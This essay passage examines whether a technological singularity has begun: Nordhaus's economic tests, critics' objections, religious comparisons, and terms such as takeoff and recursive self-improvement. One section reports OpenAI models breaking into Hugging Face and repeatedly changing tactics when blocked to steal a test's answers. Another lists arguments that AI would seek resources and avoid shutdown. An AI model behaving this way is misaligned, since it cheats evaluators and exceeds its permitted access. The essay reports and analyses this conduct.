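If a singularity means many changes in a short time, it should eventually show up in economic statistics. The economist William Nordhaus wanted to keep a "running scoreboard" of whether one was approaching, and he set out a series of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He published the final version in 2021, but the results below come from Nordhaus (2017), a revised draft that uses American data up to about 2015.

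The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. In Nordhaus's model and those of Aghion and colleagues, the effect on the whole economy depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, computers take a growing share of spending as they get cheaper, and the economy's growth rate moves closer to that of computing. If it is below 1, their share shrinks, and further progress in computing eventually makes almost no difference to the economy.

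Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, technology that makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25. Growth stays moderate for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. He counted growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity. The simulated economy passes that rate when about 80 per cent of income goes to the owners of capital.

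He then looked for six signs that the real economy was on this path.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, but the share would reach 80 per cent only in about 2100 |
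| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Computers, software and similar assets make up a rising share of capital | Yes, but they would take more than a century to reach 80 per cent |
| Statistics miss fast productivity growth, which shows up in industries outside computing | No |

Another test was whether consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest. If they did, the fastest-improving industries would come to dominate the economy. Consumers instead spent a slightly smaller share on these goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near".

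Nordhaus's tests are a useful check on claims about the economy, but his dates are less reliable. They depend on present trends continuing, and AI that could do most jobs would probably change those trends by making labour much easier to replace. Nordhaus himself saw no reason for the elasticity to stay constant. His simulation also has technology improving at a fixed 10 per cent a year and leaves out the possibility that better computers speed up the design of the next ones. His tests might therefore show nothing until long after AI had taken over AI research.

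By his own threshold, the singularity has not begun. No large economy is growing at anything like 20 per cent a year.

Mathematics looks different. It has the Jacobian counterexample and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Axios reports that by early August OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten other long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A historian of mathematics might well say that many changes came close together in 2026, though a historian of medicine or housing would have no reason to say the same of their field.

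### Objections to the facts and objections to the word

Critics of the declarations dispute either what AI can do or what to call it. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (Van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who disagreed about the facts, accepting the same test but reaching different verdicts. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, objected to the word. Shivam reports that Huang said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved, but The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

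Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk's November post by disputing that superintelligence had arrived. He said that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that robots still can't match an untrained eight-year-old. This is a strong objection to Musk's claim, since superintelligence should far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. It is much weaker evidence against a runaway loop, because an AI doesn't need to drive a car to design a better AI.

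Marcus also assessed AI's abilities against a list he had made for a bet about AGI. It named ten things that AI should be able to do as well as the best people, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay or making a Nobel-calibre discovery. In the summer of 2026, he judged that AI could do at most two of them. The Riemann proof came later and is arguably a Nobel-calibre discovery, so his count may need to go up.

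Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter made both kinds of objection in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They write that the term has a precise meaning, which they credit to Vinge: machines repeatedly improve themselves, and machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. This definition is closer to a mixture of Vinge's and Good's ideas. Vinge defined the singularity by the failure of our models, and one of his four routes to it was biological.

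Riemer and Peter say that today's AI can't make itself smarter, because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay fixed while people use it. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had the same weights afterwards as before. The weights do stay fixed, but in Good's loop each machine designs its successor, so no machine has to change itself. Similarly, species evolve even though an animal's genes hardly change during its life. Riemer and Peter's stronger point is that people still start every training run.

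Nick Bostrom also thinks AI's inability to keep learning matters. The Week quotes him comparing the use of AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", and he sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. Continual learning isn't essential to recursive self-improvement but could speed it up, because a system that learned from its work could improve between training runs.

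Riemer and Peter also object to the idea of machines surpassing people. They argue that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, since AI is better than almost anyone at drafting a contract but fails at some things any child can do. No experiment could settle which is more intelligent overall. This is a good reason not to expect one date on which machines overtake people, but researchers can still measure how well AI does a particular kind of work, including AI research.

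Much of the argument over the Hugging Face incident was about control. James Barrat, who has long warned of AI's dangers, agreed with Altman that the singularity had arrived, because AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group replied that a singularity would also need AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, and that OpenAI could still shut the models down. Crowcroft blamed incompetent security.

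The models were persistent. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days, and the models changed tactics whenever something blocked them. But they were trying to steal the answers to a test that OpenAI had given them.

None of the four meanings requires a machine to have its own goals or to escape human control. Good's machine could design its successor because its owners told it to, and a simple computer worm can escape its maker's control without being intelligent. So neither the incident nor the models' lack of independent goals is good evidence about whether a singularity has begun.

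### Would people inside it notice?

Marcus doubts that there will be a "single magic moment" that later generations call the singularity. If the change is gradual, people living through it may have no distinct event to recognise.

Bostrom compares entering a singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon can never return, yet "everything still seems the same as before". If Bostrom is right, Altman could not have known from how things seemed that humanity was past the event horizon.

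Comparing the singularity to a black hole's event horizon works well if the singularity is a point of no return, since that depends on what people can undo later and may pass without any visible sign. The comparison works badly if the singularity is a large number of changes arriving close together, because everyone would notice a century of inventions arriving in ten years. Even a traveller who felt nothing unusual near a black hole could calculate when they would cross the horizon from the hole's mass and their own path, so people may be able to measure how close they are without feeling any difference.

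The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He said that an exponential curve always looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. If a quantity doubles every year, it has risen eightfold in the past three years and will rise eightfold in the next three, whichever year it is. Feeling that one is at a turning point is therefore no evidence of being at one. Altman described the same illusion in his essay and called progress "one smooth curve", but a year later he said "This is the moment" when speaking of the singularity.

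A change in the growth rate has a beginning, unlike a smooth exponential, and people can detect a sharper change sooner. Suppose an economy grows by an average of 2 per cent a year, with random variation of 2 percentage points (one standard deviation), and economists will announce a change only when average growth since some date is two standard errors above the old average.

| What happens to growth | Years until economists can announce it |
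|---|---|
| It jumps to 20 per cent | 1 |
| It jumps to 4 per cent | 4 |
| It rises by 0.1 percentage points every year | 18 |

In the last case, growth has almost doubled by the time anyone can be confident that it has changed. People could then work out roughly when the rise began, as Seth expects. Hassabis made a similar claim about hindsight, which people can check in 2036. In June 2026 he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that in ten years people would realise they had been in the foothills.

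A gradual process can also have a threshold that people recognise as they cross it. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a control rod out of the first nuclear reactor a little at a time. After each pull, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, it kept rising although nobody moved the rod again, as Fermi had predicted, so the team knew that the chain reaction had become self-sustaining.

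Fermi's method worked because his team changed nothing else after each pull of the control rod and watched what happened. An AI company is unlikely to stop adding chips and staff for such a test, but it could run a small version by giving one research group fixed staff and computing power for a year, letting the group use each new model it built, and measuring whether its progress sped up or levelled off.

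## Why do many forecasters avoid the word?

Nick Bostrom gave up the word more than ten years before the heads of AI companies began announcing a singularity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that people had used it in many different senses and that it had gathered "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". (Millenarians expect an age of perfection, usually soon.) Most of these senses and associations were irrelevant to his argument, so he used more precise terms instead. He kept the idea and turned to the intelligence explosion in the next paragraph.

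Ord made a similar complaint in 2026, writing that futurists have borrowed "singularity" from mathematics for various turning points in technology, "often with an almost mystical undertone". Unlike Bostrom, he kept the word but used it only for a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date.

People avoid the word for six main reasons. Some affect whether a forecast is true, some whether listeners understand it, and some only what listeners think of the forecaster.

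| Reason for avoiding the word | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| It has too many meanings | Clarity |
| It suggests literal infinity | Clarity |
| It suggests an inevitable event or a fixed date | Truth, if the speaker means it |
| It sounds religious | Reputation |
| It recalls Kurzweil and a guaranteed good ending | Truth for Kurzweil's own forecasts, reputation for other people's |
| It costs the speaker credibility | Reputation |

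### Too many meanings

Ambiguity is the best reason to avoid the word. Sandberg listed nine meanings, and some common descriptions fit events that most people who use the word don't mean. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity had already happened, as the Industrial Revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. He argued that technology had grown exponentially in ways that even geniuses failed to predict, that society and people's ways of thinking had changed bewilderingly, and that age-old limits of space and time had disappeared.

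Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but his description fits the period. It covers rapid change and the failure of prediction without requiring a machine that designs better machines. Someone who expects Good's loop and someone who thinks the great change ended a century ago could therefore both say they believe in the singularity, yet disagree about almost everything that matters to a forecaster.

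The word's meaning has also changed. The blog post *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023) describes the original idea as technology improving technology in shorter and shorter cycles, until even the near future becomes unpredictable. After 2000, according to the post, people increasingly used "singularity" for a future in which human minds live on as software in pleasant simulated worlds. That is nearly the opposite of the original idea, because saying that the simulated worlds will be pleasant is a prediction about the future.

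A forecaster can deal with ambiguity by defining the word, as Ord did. This works well in a paper, where the definition appears alongside the argument, but less well in a speech or a headline. Many people who heard Hassabis's onstage remark probably never heard the definition he gave later.

### Infinity and destiny

Readers who know the mathematical term may think a forecaster who predicts a singularity expects something to become infinite. Few people expect this, but the misunderstanding lets critics dismiss the whole idea by pointing out that nothing physical grows without limit, even though a century of progress in ten years doesn't require anything to be infinite.

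The suggestion of inevitability is more serious, because some writers mean it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think the change is bound to come, while weak ones think it is likely but depends on certain conditions. Bostrom stated two such conditions in 2009: that present trends in technology continue and that superintelligence is possible.

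Fisher and Severini count Vinge among the strong transformationalists, which makes him sound more certain than he was. In 1983 he was more confident that the singularity would come than about how it would happen, and he thought the details were not important. Ten years later he added that competition would drive people to build superhuman machines, because whoever built them first had so much to gain. But his 1993 paper also explained what people would see if the singularity was not going to happen.

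Kurzweil fits the description better. His law of accelerating returns says that technology as a whole improves exponentially. He traces the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and extends it forward to a time when intelligence fills the universe. He has also called the singularity humanity's "destiny".

This kind of thinking is older than the word. In the early 1900s, about fifty years before Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" that covered technology and eventually human thought. According to Fisher and Severini, he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

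Vinge and Kurzweil usually wrote "the Singularity", with a capital letter, as if it were inevitable. That could be false, and choke-point forecasts don't need to assume it. Karnofsky, for example, left about a one-third chance that transformative AI won't arrive this century. It is easier to discuss the chance of "an intelligence explosion", because that phrase doesn't imply that there will be one.

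### The rapture of the nerds

In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. The phrase refers to the belief, held by many evangelical Christians, that Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven. *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes the remark as "clearly dismissive and ironic". In the novel, however, the nerds' prediction comes true.

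Most people now know the phrase as "the rapture of the nerds". The novelist Cory Doctorow used that version in a 2007 column for the science-fiction magazine Locus and credited it to MacLeod. Doctorow described the singularity as an apocalypse for people who believe in progress, in which the human race ends joyfully because everyone becomes software.

Religious writers have drawn the same comparison. First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, written the day before a widely publicised date for the Second Coming, lists several similarities: believers expect both events at a specific moment, accept them on faith and hope they will defeat death. The first doesn't fit Kurzweil very well, since he described the singularity as a period, not a moment.

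Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gives the most detailed version. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main features of early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world: a feeling of not belonging in the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so they can live there. He found all three in popular books about robots and AI. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) developed the comparison further, drawing mainly on books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

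| Ancient Jewish and Christian belief | Counterpart in Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Good people suffer because of the forces of evil | Minds suffer because bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| God will soon establish a new kingdom | Technology will soon create a new world in cyberspace |
| People will receive glorified, angelic bodies | People will copy their minds into machines |
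| The dead will rise | Computers will simulate the dead accurately enough to bring them back |
| God has planned these events in advance | Evolution makes them inevitable |

Kurzweil has sometimes encouraged the comparison with religion. He called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote that people need a new religion. When the makers of a documentary about him asked whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." But he denies that his forecasts are religious and says they come from data on the exponential growth of computing.

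Geraci argued that these hopes came from the surrounding religious culture, and he used Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, a traditional Japanese religion, natural and man-made objects can have spiritual power, and priests have performed rituals to welcome robots into factories. This tradition led many Japanese writers on robotics to imagine robots as companions in this world, and they had less reason to imagine escaping from the body.

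This is reasonable evidence that religion affects what people hope machines will do for them, but much weaker evidence about what machines will be able to do. It also applies to only some forecasts. Even among the writers Geraci studied, the engineer Kevin Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument for a century of progress in a decade does not depend on anyone ever being able to copy a mind into a machine.

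### Does the comparison show that the idea is false?

Geraci wrote that the religious ideas in books about the singularity deserve public debate whether or not the books' predictions are accurate, because those ideas influence which research gets money. His work therefore can't show that the predictions are wrong.

An idea can resemble a religious one and still be right. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it reminded them of Genesis, but later observations supported an expanding universe that began in a hot, dense state.

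Some critics argue that the singularity almost certainly won't come, because countless people have expected the arrival of a new world and all of them have been wrong. But the answer depends on which earlier cases they count. No prophecy of the end of the world has come true, while Hanson found two great changes in how fast the economy grows, brought by farming and industry. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's category with one it considers better. Failed prophecies of human extinction are also a biased sample, since nobody would be alive to record a correct one.

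The comparison is more useful for judging the people who expect a singularity than for judging whether one will happen. If some of them expect it because they are afraid of dying, their confidence is weak evidence that it is coming, so it is better to examine their arguments and data than to count how many of them agree. Likewise, sceptics' doubt is weak evidence against a forecast if they reject it mainly because they find it embarrassing.

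Avoiding the word hasn't ended the comparison to religion. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" mainly targeted the kind of scenario in Bostrom's book, which had already dropped "singularity". According to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), Cegłowski called the fear of superintelligent AI "Religion 2.0", with a promise of immortality and a God that people build themselves. Thelot's essay about today's technologists, *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), returns to Geraci's analysis. Critics seem to react to the content of the forecasts at least as much as to the word.

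Cegłowski also argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be increased, and that even Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. This is a sensible warning against assuming that a very intelligent machine could do anything. But his claim that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment" now looks wrong. Researchers test whether AI systems break out of restricted environments, and METR has estimated how much AI speeds up AI development.

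### Kurzweil and the good ending

For many people, "singularity" means Kurzweil's version. Forecasters who disagree with him may avoid the word so that nobody attributes his views to them, though some of them agree with him about how dramatic the change will be.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, is an example. In an online exchange about the word, someone asked whether his objection to Kurzweil was to the idea of a very quick change from scarcity to a utopia of plenty. Bensinger replied that this part of Kurzweil's view was "100% fine" and that he expected an even sharper transition.

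He objected to Kurzweil's method and to his neglect of risk. He thought Kurzweil had an almost mystical faith in surface trends such as economic growth, and gave exact dates for inventions without explaining what would cause them to arrive then. The 2045 date has this weakness because it depends on a threshold of computing capacity that Kurzweil never clearly justified.

On risk, Bensinger said that Kurzweil rejected five claims that Yudkowsky had set out in reply to him:

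- An intelligence explosion could make AI far more capable than people.
- A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.
- Most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.
- Human values are too complicated to sum up in a simple rule.
- A future that left out even one important value could be worth very little.

Together, these claims imply that superintelligence could easily be disastrous unless its designers were very careful. They are disputed, but they concern what would happen after an intelligence explosion, not whether "singularity" is a good name for it. Nate Soares, who has led MIRI, said in the same discussion that he still used "singularity" for the event and "post-singularity" for the time after it.

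The word's association with a good ending can cause confusion. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critical survey of speculation about AI, defines the technological singularity as an irreversible but "benevolent" merging of human and machine intelligence. It lists Vinge among the people who developed the idea, although his 1993 paper discussed human extinction. Under this definition, a warning that the singularity might kill everyone would contradict itself, so researchers who want to give that warning have a good reason to choose another word.

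### The movement and the institute that changed its name

The word also became the name of a movement. In 1991 Mark Potts, who wrote under the name Mark Plus, defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The term later came to mean someone who works to bring one about. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) described the singularity as possible, beneficial to the world and worth working toward. It also described the event as secular and non-mystical, evidently because he expected readers to suspect otherwise.

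In the same year, Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted superintelligence to come sooner, but within eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be kind, and he turned to making such a machine safe. The institute therefore spent most of its existence warning about an event that Yudkowsky had described as good in his own principles.

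The institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2009 Kurzweil and others opened Singularity University at a NASA research centre in California. The two organisations now had very similar names, although the institute was increasingly concerned with the dangers of superintelligence and the university taught people how to use fast-improving technologies.

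Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name as part of the deal. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In announcing the change, MIRI (2013) gave several reasons:

- People might confuse the institute with the university.
- Researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".
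- An organisation's work can change, so a general name lasts longer.
- The new name suited a shift toward technical research.

The announcement didn't mention religion or Kurzweil, and it said that supporters had positive associations with the old name. Some readers suspected that the institute also wanted to drop an embarrassing word. The comment about a "partisan" name gives this some support, but the institute had just sold its conference to Singularity University, so it had an obvious reason not to criticise the word in public.

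A month later, MIRI (2013) wrote that its new website reflected a move away from "movement-building". A movement needs a name its members can rally around, but a research institute has to recruit mathematicians who may not share its founders' expectations, which is easier with a neutral name. MIRI's mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, so the change of name is no evidence that MIRI had become less confident such intelligence was coming.

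### What the word costs a speaker

The evidence that "singularity" damages a speaker's credibility is mostly indirect. Fisher and Severini found that most economists who study AI avoid terms such as "accelerating returns" and even "intelligence explosion", and write instead about wages, productivity and inequality. Some of those economists still conclude that AI could transform the economy within decades. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a best-seller and was endorsed by Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel, but nobody knows how much his choice of words helped.

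Someone could test quite cheaply whether the word "singularity" makes readers trust a forecast less, by giving two groups the same forecast with the word in only one version and asking how far they trusted it. Without such a test, it is hard to tell how much of the distrust comes from the word and how much from the surprising claim. The policy researcher Helen Toner told the United States Congress in 2024 that people in policy often treated talk of AGI as either a fantasy or a marketing ploy. They did so even though "AGI" is a more technical term with no connection to the Rapture, so changing the term doesn't remove the problem.

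A word's reputation can change without any change in the truth of the idea. Bostrom describes how the term "AI" became unwelcome among academics and funders in the late 1980s, after expensive projects had disappointed their backers. Technical work continued, and researchers now freely use the term in paper titles. A forecaster who had judged the field's future by its name's reputation in 1990 would have done badly.

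### Can avoiding the word hide a radical forecast?

Fisher and Severini think many writers have dropped the language of the singularity but kept its assumptions. Their example is *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman distances himself from Singularitarians but still expects exponential progress to continue and bring changes that people will barely be able to control. Fisher and Severini read him as replacing Kurzweil's cosmic destiny with a picture of technology as an unstoppable force. Altman wrote similarly in 2021, when he predicted "Moore's Law for everything" and an "unstoppable" future, four years before he published *The Gentle Singularity*.

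They make a subtler charge against Bostrom, that surveys like the one he relied on could turn Singularitarian beliefs into respectable-looking statistics. He rejected arguments from long-run growth curves and used surveys of experts to suggest when human-level AI might arrive, but the experts may have got their expectations from Vinge and Kurzweil. About 68 per cent of respondents had come from conferences run by the survey's creators, and only 31 per cent of those invited had replied.

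The selection problem is real, but it matters less given AI Impacts' later surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to their combined forecasts, human-level AI was also more likely than not this century. That view is therefore common well outside the circles that Bostrom surveyed. Fisher and Severini also show only that Vinge or Kurzweil might have influenced the people who answered, not that they did.

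Comparing the forecasts is a better way to see whether the choice of words hides anything. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every decade, progress would be about 23 times as fast in 2045 as in 2000. Amodei, who rejected "the Singularity", expected biology to speed up about tenfold and was open to a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Kurzweil's covers all technology and Amodei's only biology, but a reader couldn't tell from the numbers which writer had rejected the word.

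Amodei said clearly what he was rejecting, but someone who heard only that the head of Anthropic doesn't believe in the singularity might well think he expects the next few decades to be fairly ordinary.

A hasty reader could misread Bostrom's book in the same way. Two pages before he stops using the word, he repeats Hanson's figure of a world economy that doubles about every two weeks, which means 26 doublings, or about 67-million-fold growth, in one year. He doesn't predict such growth, but it is more extreme than anything in Kurzweil's account of 2045.

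The word can also make a forecast sound more extreme than it is. Someone who associates it with Vinge would expect something far more sudden than Altman's "gentle" singularity. Forecasters can prevent both mistakes by saying how much faster they expect progress to become, for how long, and with what probability. Karnofsky did much of this in 2021, and his one-in-six chance of a galaxy-wide civilisation made clear how bold his forecast was.

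## Which terms have replaced it, and what do they leave out?

Forecasters who stop using the word "singularity" usually switch to a narrower term. Six are common, and each names the cause, the process or the result of a great change.

| Term | Introduced or defined by | What it names | Can anyone measure it? | Does it imply many changes close together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | A process and its cause | Partly, by the pace of AI progress | Only in AI |
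| Takeoff | Bostrom and others | A process | Only with a defined start and end | Only in AI |
| Transformative AI | Karnofsky, 2016 | A cause, defined by its result | Only once the result appears | Large changes, perhaps spread over decades |
| Explosive economic growth | Economists, with various thresholds | A result | Yes | Yes, if they raise output |
| Recursive self-improvement | Probably Yudkowsky, 2001 | A cause | Depends on the definition | No |
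| Self-sustaining acceleration | Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | A process | Yes, with data from AI companies | Only in AI |

None of the six terms names an event, though a forecaster can use some of them to define one, such as the arrival of transformative AI.

### A process, an event or an outcome

Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, asked online whether "singularity" was still a useful term. He had noticed people using it less, although many of them still expected an intelligence explosion, even if a "slow" one. His question began the exchange in which Rob Bensinger defended part of Kurzweil's view.

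Bensinger offered several replacements. "Rapid capability gain" meant fast progress from AI with little effect on the world to AI with an enormous effect. A "hard takeoff" was a discontinuous rapid capability gain, and an intelligence explosion was a hard takeoff caused by recursive self-improvement. By these definitions, an intelligence explosion can't be slow, though Ladish had just mentioned a slow one.

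Ladish objected to "intelligence explosion" for a different reason. It sounded to him like a process, and he wanted a word for the outcome. Nate Soares replied that he kept "singularity" for the event.

This isn't quite what Ladish wanted. Industrialisation, for example, was a process, the opening of the first cotton mill was an event, and an industrial society was the outcome. Soares's term for the period afterwards, "post-singularity", is closer, but it doesn't describe what the world would be like then.

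The difference matters because an intelligence explosion can happen without leading to a world run by superintelligence. AI might improve explosively for a year and then stop at a ceiling only slightly above human ability. A forecast of an intelligence explosion would then be right, but a forecast of a world run by superintelligence would be wrong.

### Explosions and takeoffs

Bostrom stopped using "singularity" partly because it had too many senses, but "intelligence explosion" now has several too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* connects it with many new technologies in rapid succession, from miracle drugs to automated armies. Ord's use of the term includes growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is the meaning of "singularity" that hardly anyone believes in.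 A century of progress in a decade could therefore follow an intelligence explosion in the first sense, even if there were never one in Cunningham and colleagues' sense.

"Takeoff" has a similar problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used it for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A takeoff in this sense is a gap between two events. Alexander's middle estimate of four years from AGI to genius-level AI would be a moderate takeoff.

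In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on the economy instead. Under this definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Anyone can check this against published statistics. But doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Two people can both predict a "slow takeoff" even if one expects change over several decades and the other expects the fastest economic growth in history.

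In the exchange, Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky, who preferred not to compare AI with people because AI surpasses them "in bits and pieces". Yudkowsky measured rapid capability gain from the point where AI can do moderately impressive things to the point where it could destroy the world. This avoids arguing over what counts as human-level, but nobody could safely test whether AI had reached the second point.

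### Naming the effect

Karnofsky introduced "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. The definition covers any kind of AI, but it doesn't require the changes to come quickly. The Industrial Revolution took generations, so AI could meet the definition even if its effects took sixty years to spread.

In his 2021 posts, Karnofsky therefore concentrated on a more specific kind of AI, which he called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". By speeding up research, PASTA could bring forward many inventions at once. He estimated a chance of more than 10 per cent that it would be developed by 2036, and about 50 per cent by 2060.

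For comparison, he cited a report that used almost no information about AI except how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort they had made. It put the chance of AGI at 8 per cent by 2036 and 13 per cent by 2060. The two forecasts are for different events, but they can be compared because AGI, as defined, could do everything PASTA does. PASTA must therefore be at least as likely as AGI to arrive by any given date. Two forecasts of "the singularity" couldn't be compared this way without knowing what each forecaster meant by the term.

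"Explosive economic growth" is easier to measure. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, defined it as growth in the world economy of more than 30 per cent a year. Ten years at 30 per cent would multiply output almost 14-fold, about as much as 89 years at 3 per cent, which is close to a century of economic growth in a decade.

Others use different thresholds. Nordhaus used 20 per cent, while Karnofsky thought PASTA might bring growth of 100 per cent or more. Davidson and colleagues count any growth that is faster than exponential. An economy whose growth rate rose from 2 per cent by a tenth of a percentage point every year would meet their definition immediately, but would take 280 years to reach Open Philanthropy's threshold of 30 per cent. Steady growth of 35 per cent would meet Open Philanthropy's definition but not theirs, because it is only exponential.

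Growth figures also don't show what caused the growth. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 per cent in 2022 because companies had started pumping oil off its coast, which took no new science. This is a good reason to apply the threshold to the whole world, where one oil field makes little difference. But even a worldwide threshold would not be met if an AI escaped human control in a year when the world economy grew by only 3 per cent.

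### Who improves the machine?

Cunningham and colleagues found that people use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. They trace its popularity to Yudkowsky, who may also have coined it. The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could include almost every technology in history. The strictest requires a technology to have fully automated its own improvement. Some definitions in between require acceleration or a feedback loop, but not full automation.

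The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" can change within weeks, and so can the answer to whether it has begun. In early May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI that helps speed up AI research, and reported that Anthropic was already seeing signs of this. In June, Anthropic reserved it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and wrote that "we are not there yet".

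Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped write the June piece. In May he had told Axios he saw a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Because he described the event, the forecast is clear whichever definition the listener prefers. He still used the older word later that month, when he published a short story in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that imagined a positive singularity.

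The strict definition of recursive self-improvement leaves out much that would matter to a forecaster. For example, it excludes a future Anthropic describes in which AI does most of the work of AI development while people still set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, which might lead to many other changes.

Cunningham and colleagues replace "singularity" with two terms. They call AI research "automatable" when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that AI progress keeps speeding up while its inputs stay fixed.

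Full automation of AI research and accelerating AI progress can each happen without the other. AI might take over all the research, and progress might still slow down because the remaining ideas are too hard to find. Or people might keep doing a fifth of the work, with no new staff or chips, while each better model helped them enough to make the next improvement come faster.

Self-sustaining acceleration is the most carefully defined of the six terms, and the 15 per cent test for it uses quantities that companies could measure. But the test shows only whether progress speeds up, not by how much. AI progress would pass even if its pace rose by only 1 per cent a year on fixed inputs. The test also concerns only AI, so forecasters can't use it to predict when a disease will be cured.

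### Repairing the old word

Some writers have tried to fix the term "singularity" instead of replacing it. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), the philosopher Max More separated three versions: a "wall" beyond which nobody can usefully forecast, a runaway AI that leaves people behind, and a "surge". He expected the surge, in which technology would transform human life rapidly but without a discontinuity, at a rate nowhere near infinite. People could go through it in stages, perhaps achieving very long lives before superintelligence. His best guess was the middle of this century, and he thought it would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100.

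Max More also wanted to remove the term's religious overtones. He worried that a singularity with a fixed date, brought about by other people's work, would attract those hoping for salvation. He already knew of people who hoped to live for a very long time but didn't exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died.

Kurzweil welcomed the term "surge" but changed its meaning. He said a surge was compatible with exponential growth, which starts slowly and becomes explosive after the "knee of the curve". But a smooth exponential has no knee, so Kurzweil's surge lacks the starting date that More's "phase change" needs.

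In August 2025, More returned to the subject in "The Non-Singular Singularity", an essay in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. He asked whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon, his name for the wall. The question makes sense only if these are three separate things, and separating them is the essay's main improvement on the single word "singularity".

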